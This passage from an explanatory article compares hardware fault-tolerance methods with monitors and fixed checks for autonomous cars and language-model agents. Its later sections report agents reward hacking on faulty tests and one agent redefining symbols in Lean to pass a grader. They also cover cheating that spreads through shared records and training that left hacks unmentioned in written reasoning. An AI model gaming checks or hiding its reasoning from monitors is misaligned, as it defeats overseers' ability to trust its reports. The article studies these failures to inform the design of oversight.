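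In both misses, the detector labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has the true label of every object. A real car has no such labels, so the new rule won't close the gap unless the car's monitor also has another sensor that can tell people from statues.

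A monitor can more easily catch a missed pedestrian if the detector had detected that person earlier. In one scenario, glare hid a person for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking that person and nothing explained the disappearance. This check would not work for someone the detector had never detected, because the monitor would have no track of them.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

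Designers have usually kept learned outputs out of the monitor. If the monitor relies on the network it checks, one error can make both fail. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit unverifiable information such as learned outputs in the safety layer.

Keeping the monitor separate from the learned component makes the monitor less capable. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, detects obstacles from LiDAR with a geometric method instead of a neural network. The method provably finds any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. But it can't detect lane markings, so the system may brake hard for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

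Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the lane positions that a neural network has detected. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane.

The proof represents the driving software as a graph, with an arrow wherever an error in one function can cause an error in another. The safety layer protects against errors in one function, here the learned obstacle detector. It may use another learned function only if no path of arrows connects that function with the detector in either direction. It may not use a function that feeds the detector, because one error there could make both the detector and the safety layer fail. The proof also excludes functions that depend on the detector, because using them would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

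The design keeps the earlier guarantee that the car stays safe when the obstacle detector is the only part that fails, provided that the lane positions are correct, the sensors work and the obstacles do not move. Bansal and colleagues argue that relying on the lane positions adds no new requirement, because a car with wrong lane positions is already in danger of drifting into traffic.

That argument understates the added risk when both functions fail. Let f₁ be the chance that wrong lanes alone lead to unsafe behaviour, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so when nothing corrects it, and f₃ the chance that wrong lanes make the safety layer fail. If both functions are wrong, the chance of unsafe behaviour is

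- f₁ with Perception Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer.

With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 10%, about 50% and 91%. The risk increases fivefold in this example, although the paper describes the extra risk as marginal.

How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. If each fails independently in one situation in 10,000, both fail in one in 100 million. But the proof's definition of independence allows the two functions to share an input. In the experiments, a single network produced both the lanes and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare could spoil both. If 5% of the failures had such a common cause, joint failures would be about 500 times as frequent. The path test doesn't measure how often the functions fail together, so a designer would need to test them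 together in bad conditions.

Bansal and colleagues ran each system ten times in a simulator, with the network made to overlook a parked obstacle.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Collisions, obstacle near the lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
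| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The improvement from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiments assumed that lane detection was always correct, so they measured the benefit of using learned information but not the risk.

Before overriding an unsafe plan, the safety layer can also tell the network's planner about the obstacle and ask for a new plan. It accepts the new plan only if that plan passes the same safety check, and otherwise brakes. This keeps the guarantee because every action has either passed the check or comes from the fallback. In a separate simulator, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with an overlooked obstacle in its lane.

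### How to judge a monitor

In 2022, Joris Guerin and colleagues proposed judging a safety monitor by three quantities: safety gain (the harm the monitor prevents), residual hazard (the harm that still occurs) and availability cost (the useful work lost to its interventions). Measuring them requires running the same situations with and without the monitor.

In the table above, both monitors prevented all ten collisions, so they had the same safety gain and zero residual hazard, although ten runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 31%. They reduced availability by different amounts. With the obstacle near the lane, where the network alone was safe, Perception Simplex lost nine of ten routes and Synergistic Simplex lost three.

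An alarm prevents harm only if the fallback has time to act, so counting correct alarms isn't enough to show that a monitor prevents harm. In the braking example, an alarm 30 metres from the obstacle would be correct, but the car would still hit the obstacle at more than 9 m/s.

As with hardware alarms, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones when hazards are rare, and a test with equal numbers of safe and dangerous runs would not reveal this. Yang and Wang saw no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which they calculate is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Suppose one trip in 1,000 involves a real hazard. In 100,000 trips, a monitor that detects 93.5% of hazards would catch about 94 of the 100. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, it would also raise about 3,600 false alarms, or 38 for each real one. If every alarm caused an emergency stop on a busy road, the monitor might cause more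 accidents than it prevented.

How readily a monitor should intervene depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors can reopen needlessly many times without doing much harm, whereas a needless pull-up can ruin a pilot's mission. They also suggest recording how often the monitor intervenes, how much it changes each command, and how early it acts. A monitor that acts too early may have perfect safety results in tests and still be useless, because its users will turn it off.

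### Fixed rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that send email or run commands. Each call passes through ordinary software, which can check it against fixed rules before the tool runs.

| Rule | Example | What it blocks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | The agent may read invoices and send emails | Deleting a database | A permitted email contains false figures |
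| Argument limit | No refund above $100 | A refund of $5,000 | The agent issues fifty refunds of $100 |
| Required confirmation | A person approves payments to new accounts | A payment nobody has seen | The person approves a fraudulent payment |
| Valid format | A delivery date must be a real date | 31 February | The date is real but wrong |

A rule that keeps a running total can stop the fifty refunds. Suppose the daily limit is $500, the agent has already refunded $460, and it now proposes a refund of $60. The software adds the two, gets $520 and blocks the refund. Like the Simplex algorithm, it checks the state that an action would lead to before allowing the action.

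AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules for monitoring AI agents, published in 2025 by researchers at Singapore Management University. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The researchers report that their rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated household robots, with delays of milliseconds. Rules that a language model wrote for the robots identified about 71% of the risky cases.

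These results show that written rules can stop many known kinds of dangerous action with almost no extra computation. They are weaker evidence that rules can stop dangers nobody thought of when writing them, and an agent that can run code has many ways to do the same thing. A rule against the usual command for deleting files won't stop a short program that deletes them. It is safer to run the agent under an account without permission to delete anything, because that limit applies to every method.

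Rules of this kind also can't express most of what makes an agent's work good. Software can check that an email goes to an approved address, but no simple formula can determine whether the email is misleading, whether the user would have wanted it sent, or whether a summary leaves out the important point. An operator could use another language model to judge these things, but that would be a learned check rather than a fixed one.

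Language models and similar networks are also entering vehicles and robots. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for such systems. The model helps describe the surroundings as objects and distances, and it may suggest rules, but separate tools check its output. They also want a learned component to report "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it was designed for, so that the monitor can switch to the fallback early. The proposal is a research agenda, and its value will depend on whether the description matches the real scene, because a rule about pedestrians can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the description.

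### Where a monitor and fallback can work

The arrangement protects against a hazard only if people can write the hazard down, the monitor can observe it in time, and a safe fallback exists.

| Hazard | Can people write it down? | Can the monitor observe it? | Is there a safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 flying into the ground | Yes | Yes, with position data and a terrain map | Yes, a pull-up |
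| Agent overspending its budget | Yes | Yes, if every payment passes through the check | Yes, refuse the payment |
| Car's detector mistaking a person for a statue | Yes | Only with another reliable sensor | Usually, braking |
| Robot dropping a heavy load when it stops | Yes | Yes | Not if stopping releases its grip |
| Chatbot giving subtly bad advice | Only in part | Rarely | Yes, decline to answer |

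Whether a fallback is safe can change from moment to moment. Auto GCAS must not pull up during a landing or while the jet is refuelling in the air, so its designers made it inactive then, leaving the pilot without its protection. A car that stops in its lane is safe on an empty street but not in a motorway tunnel. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave them split between two databases, so its designers need to provide a way to undo the partial move before they can treat stopping as safe.

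## Which hardware assumptions hold for learned behaviour

Engineers build reliable computers from parts that sometimes fail. AI safety researchers disagree about whether reliable AI systems can be built from unreliable models in the same way. The answer depends largely on whether learned components meet the assumptions that make hardware checks work.

### The Godzilla debate

The computer scientist James Mickens wrote a comic essay about a hardware designer who reads that software could detect and repair a chip's errors. Software barely works even on good hardware, he wrote, so this is like asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth applied the joke to plans in which one AI oversees another, or two AIs debate each other, and called them "Godzilla strategies".

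Wentworth objected that these plans are brittle. Something unexpected always goes wrong, and people may not notice, because they are using the second AI to find problems they can't find themselves. Fixing a plan's known weaknesses leaves the unknown ones in place. Wentworth also argued that anyone who understood a model's internals well enough to trust such a plan would hardly need the second AI.

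Several commenters replied that software repairs hardware errors every day. Storage systems rebuild lost data from copies, networks resend damaged messages, and servers restart programs that have stalled. One commenter argued that if a model fails with probability p and its checker with probability q, the whole system fails with probability pq.

But q has to be the chance that the checker fails when the model has failed. Suppose the model fails once in 1,000 cases and the checker is wrong once in 100. If their errors are independent, a failure gets through undetected once in 100,000 cases. If the checker tends to fail on the same inputs as the model and misses half of the model's failures, a failure gets through once in 2,000 cases. The checker could still be right 99% of the time overall, because the model's failures are so rare.

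The commenters' better argument is that a checker can be much simpler than the system it checks. A short program can verify a route that a complicated program planned, and the Simplex monitors in the previous section work on the same principle. People can read a fixed check's rule and sometimes prove what it will catch, so Wentworth's objection applies mainly to learned checkers.

Wentworth answered that error-correcting codes rest on the theory of Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming, which proves how many flipped bits a code can find and how much extra storage it needs. Alignment has no comparable theory, and Wentworth would be far more optimistic about using one AI to oversee another if it had one.

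That is a real difference, but theory covers only part of hardware practice. It proves that SECDED corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but doesn't predict how many bits a real defect will flip. ByteDance and Google found faulty accelerators without a theory of how chips fail, because they could reliably recognise errors by repeating the calculation. Measurement can partly replace theory where people can recognise errors afterwards, but they often can't recognise errors in a model's advice.

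Another commenter argued that hardware engineering relies on failures being random and mostly independent. Failures that are neither random nor independent are a security problem, and the designer has to assume an intelligent opponent. In the CRC example from the section on memory and links, the sender transmits 1101001, which is the message 1101 followed by its remainder. The receiver can detect noise that changes one of these bits. But an attacker who wants to change the message to 1111 can calculate the new remainder, 111, and send 1111111. The receiver gets a remainder of zero and accepts the false message.

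Some fixed security checks do work against an opponent. A digital signature depends on a secret key, so an attacker who knows the rule still can't produce a valid signature. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them by rephrasing its command. The commenter's larger worry was future systems more capable than the people who design the checks. Such a system might find a flaw in the software that enforces the permission, and testing against today's models can't rule that out.

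### Landry's argument about higher layers

Forrest Landry, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, argues more broadly that each new layer of a system brings new kinds of error, and that what counts as an error becomes more ambiguous. According to a summary of his argument on the EA Forum, an error at the lowest layer is a flipped bit, which a spare copy can correct. One layer up, it is a damaged message, which a CRC detects. Among applications, it may be a malicious program, which antivirus software finds by its known features. In a neural network, it may be a hidden tendency to misbehave after a particular input.

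Ambiguity often increases at higher layers, but not always. A mathematical proof written by a language model comes from the top layer, yet a proof checker can accept or reject it exactly. A bfloat16 matrix product is several layers lower, but its checksum needs a tolerance for rounding. How exact a check can be depends on how well people can specify the result they want.

Landry also argues that monitoring all the effects of a piece of code takes more code than the piece itself. Checksums are a partial counterexample, since they verify n³ multiplications with about 8n² operations. But they verify only the product, whereas Landry means every effect on the surrounding world, including effects too small to measure. If safety required tracking all these effects, no monitor could provide it. Fixed checks are useful because many hazards have a few measurable signs, such as a jet's height above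 the ground.

The summary also cites research on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a chosen input triggers. Someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find, even with full access to the weights. A limit on the model's actions still holds if the backdoor is never found. For example, a trigger can't make an agent exceed a $500 daily spending limit, though that limit wouldn't stop a trigger that made the agent give bad advice.

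These arguments leave three assumptions to test: that someone has defined the right answer, that failures are independent, and that the faulty part doesn't adapt to the check.

### Has someone defined the right answer?

Arithmetic defines the correct result of a matrix product, up to rounding. Some language model outputs have an equally clear standard. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, regardless of how the factors were found.

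Machine-checked proofs extend this to much harder problems. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Such a proof can show that software has a particular security property. People have rarely verified software this way because it takes so much labour. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, the best-known example, took 20 person-years, but a language model could do much of that work.

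Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, because a wrong proof fails the check. Learned components can therefore make fixed checks practical in more places. But each proof covers only the property it states. Suppose a model proves that programs using a certain library can't crash from a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and their inputs stay below a certain size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the library does what its users need.

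A check can also fail because it tests a slightly different statement from the one people meant. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems and submitted proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. The grading system searched each submission for banned words, compared parts of its code with the original problem, and ran it through Lean, but didn't fully check that the proof established the intended statement.

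One agent found that it could redefine mathematical symbols inside a submission, which made hard problems trivial. For example, if "=" is redefined to hold between any two numbers, 2 + 2 = 5 is easy to prove. Lean correctly checked the statement it received, but that statement was no longer the original problem. A stricter grader could take all definitions from a file that agents can't change, which would be another fixed check.

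Sometimes a check contains a wrong answer. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code just to satisfy the test. Researchers call the last option reward hacking. Like a faulty hardware test, a faulty test of an agent's work can cause false alarms, but it can also reward the agent for cheating.

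Nobody can write even a roughly correct test for most advice. For example, whether someone should accept a job depends on their finances, family and hopes. A fixed check can confirm that a model added up the salary correctly and quoted the contract accurately, but not that its advice was good. The person may not know whether it was good even years later.

### Are failures independent?

A majority vote works well only if the voters make different mistakes. When the voters are copies of the same calculation, a common cause of error quickly reduces the benefit, as the section on running calculations twice showed. Engineers once hoped to avoid common causes in software by asking separate teams to write the same program.

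In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

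Individually, the versions were very good. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times in the million tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Given the individual failure rates, independent failures would have coincided on only about 126 inputs. Programmers who had never spoken to each other had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, such as special cases in the geometry.

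By their counts, voting among three versions helped, but far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. In an average group of three, at least two were wrong on about 37 inputs in a million. That rate is 19 times lower than a single version's, while independence would have made it more than 600 times lower.

Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text and often by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the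 same mistakes even when different companies had built them.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option may be more plausible than the others, but it is still a problem for voting. If two models out of three choose that option, the vote returns it, and nothing signals a disagreement. Using copies of one model is worse. Random sampling can make the copies answer differently, so a vote may remove occasional errors, but it can't remove an error that all the copies share.

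Learned checkers have the same weakness. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) reports that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

### When one failure causes the next

Agents can make each other fail even if their errors would otherwise be independent. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, many of them in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Agents cheated 94% of the time when the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

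These two percentages come from live teams, so part of the gap may reflect differences between problems, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too. Experiments in which Vaid controlled the record provide better evidence. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the share of agents that cheated, as shown below.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
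|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

A simple calculation shows what this kind of copying could do to a vote. Suppose three agents work on a problem, each cheating with probability 0.04, independently of the others. At least two will cheat with probability

3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ ≈ 0.5%.

Now suppose the agents work one after another, and each cheats with probability 0.94 if an earlier one has. If the first agent cheats, at least one of the other two almost certainly will, which contributes 0.04 × 0.996. If the first is honest, the other two must both cheat, which contributes 0.96 × 0.04 × 0.94. Voting therefore produces a cheat 7.6% of the time, nearly twice the 4% rate of a single agent. Hiding the agents' work from each other until all have finished would remove this effect.

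Detecting a cheat doesn't reliably stop agents from copying it if it stays in the record. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected". The rejected examples may not explain all 59 cases. In a different experiment, agents were told that code passing the tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated with an empty record.

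Hardware engineers use containment to keep damaged memory away from other programs. An operator of AI agents could likewise delete rejected work from the shared record instead of only labelling it. Restarting agents may also help. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

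Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and showed each agent recent code from six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while other agents cheated 2% of the time. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, 30% of agents were cheating. That share was 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

Cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary work.

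Nobody planted the exploit in DeepMind's experiment. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that it spread in 27 minutes and that 14% of the agents cheated, although their instructions forbade it. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating. Some also audited suspicious proofs and proposed repairs to the grading system, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*

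This is evidence for both sides of the Godzilla debate. Many agents failed together, as the commenter who made the security argument would expect, but other agents running the same model found an error that the fixed grader had accepted. Their reports were useful because people could confirm the exploit by reading the code. A learned checker is easier to trust when it must produce evidence that a person or a fixed rule can verify.

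### Does the faulty part adapt to the check?

A defective multiplier doesn't learn to pass a test, but selection can have a similar, weaker effect in hardware. If an operator removes every chip that fails a certain test, the defects left in the cluster are the ones the test misses.

Training selects a model's behaviour in the same way, but over very many attempts. It strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because a check misses it. A check that worked on an untrained behaviour may therefore stop working once the check's results influence training.

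Google estimated the size of this effect from an existing small training run. Models such as Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. In this run, the training process could see the written reasoning and so put direct pressure on it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report:

| Measure | Change during training |
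|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks with no mention in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Those with some mention fell only from about 89 to 80, so the reasoning that mentioned a hack probably also contained fewer suspicious words.

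This was a single small run that did not feed into any released model. But Google also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the direct pressure is the likely cause.

In its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google undertakes to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It still uses their alarms to find and repair weak points in its training environments, as the blogger thezvi notes in his own *Gemini 4 Argon*. Those repairs create some indirect pressure towards behaviour that the monitors miss, because each one removes only behaviour that they can detect. The pressure is much weaker than a penalty at every training step would create, and ignoring the alarms would waste the information.

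Developers can measure the remaining damage with a separate check that never influences training. If the monitor reports fewer hacks but the separate check doesn't, the model has probably adapted to the monitor.

Reward hacking rates now differ widely between models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates from the security company Gray Swan's tests of agents in 25 scenarios: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and more than 10% for several others. At 0.8%, an agent with 500 opportunities to cheat each day would do so about four times. Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's 84 cases, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

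An agent's weights stay the same once training ends, but the agent can still adapt during a task by reading error messages and trying again. The DeepMind agent found the weakness in its grader this way. An operator should therefore ask whether a rule would still work if the agent knew exactly what the rule was. A list of banned words wouldn't, because the agent could use other words. A spending limit would still work if the payment software enforced it and the agent couldn't modify that software.

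### What carries over from each method

The table applies the three assumptions to the main hardware methods. It includes watchdog timers, which restart a computer if an expected signal doesn't arrive in time.

| Hardware method | What carries over to learned behaviour | On what condition | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Asking for extra evidence with an answer, such as a proof that a fixed checker can test | The checker tests the exact property that people want | Automatic repair of a wrong or misleading answer |
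| Voting | Removing occasional slips by taking the majority answer | The models make different mistakes and can't copy each other | Correcting a mistake that most of the models share |
| Checksums | Comparing totals that must agree, such as an agent's payments and the bank's records | The two totals come from separate sources, and the agent can't change both | Finding a false statement or bad decision that leaves the totals intact |
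| Replay | Reproducing a bad answer, and showing that a chip error didn't cause it | The operator has kept the inputs and random seed, and the software is deterministic | Correcting the answer, because the same weights repeat the mistake |
| Watchdog timers | Stopping an agent that hangs or exceeds its time limit | The agent can't reset the timer without making progress | Noticing an agent that works steadily towards the wrong goal |
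| Fallback | Handing control to a simpler program, or refusing an action | The hazard is written down, the monitor can observe it in time, and the alternative is safe | Judging whether the model's choices within the limits are good |
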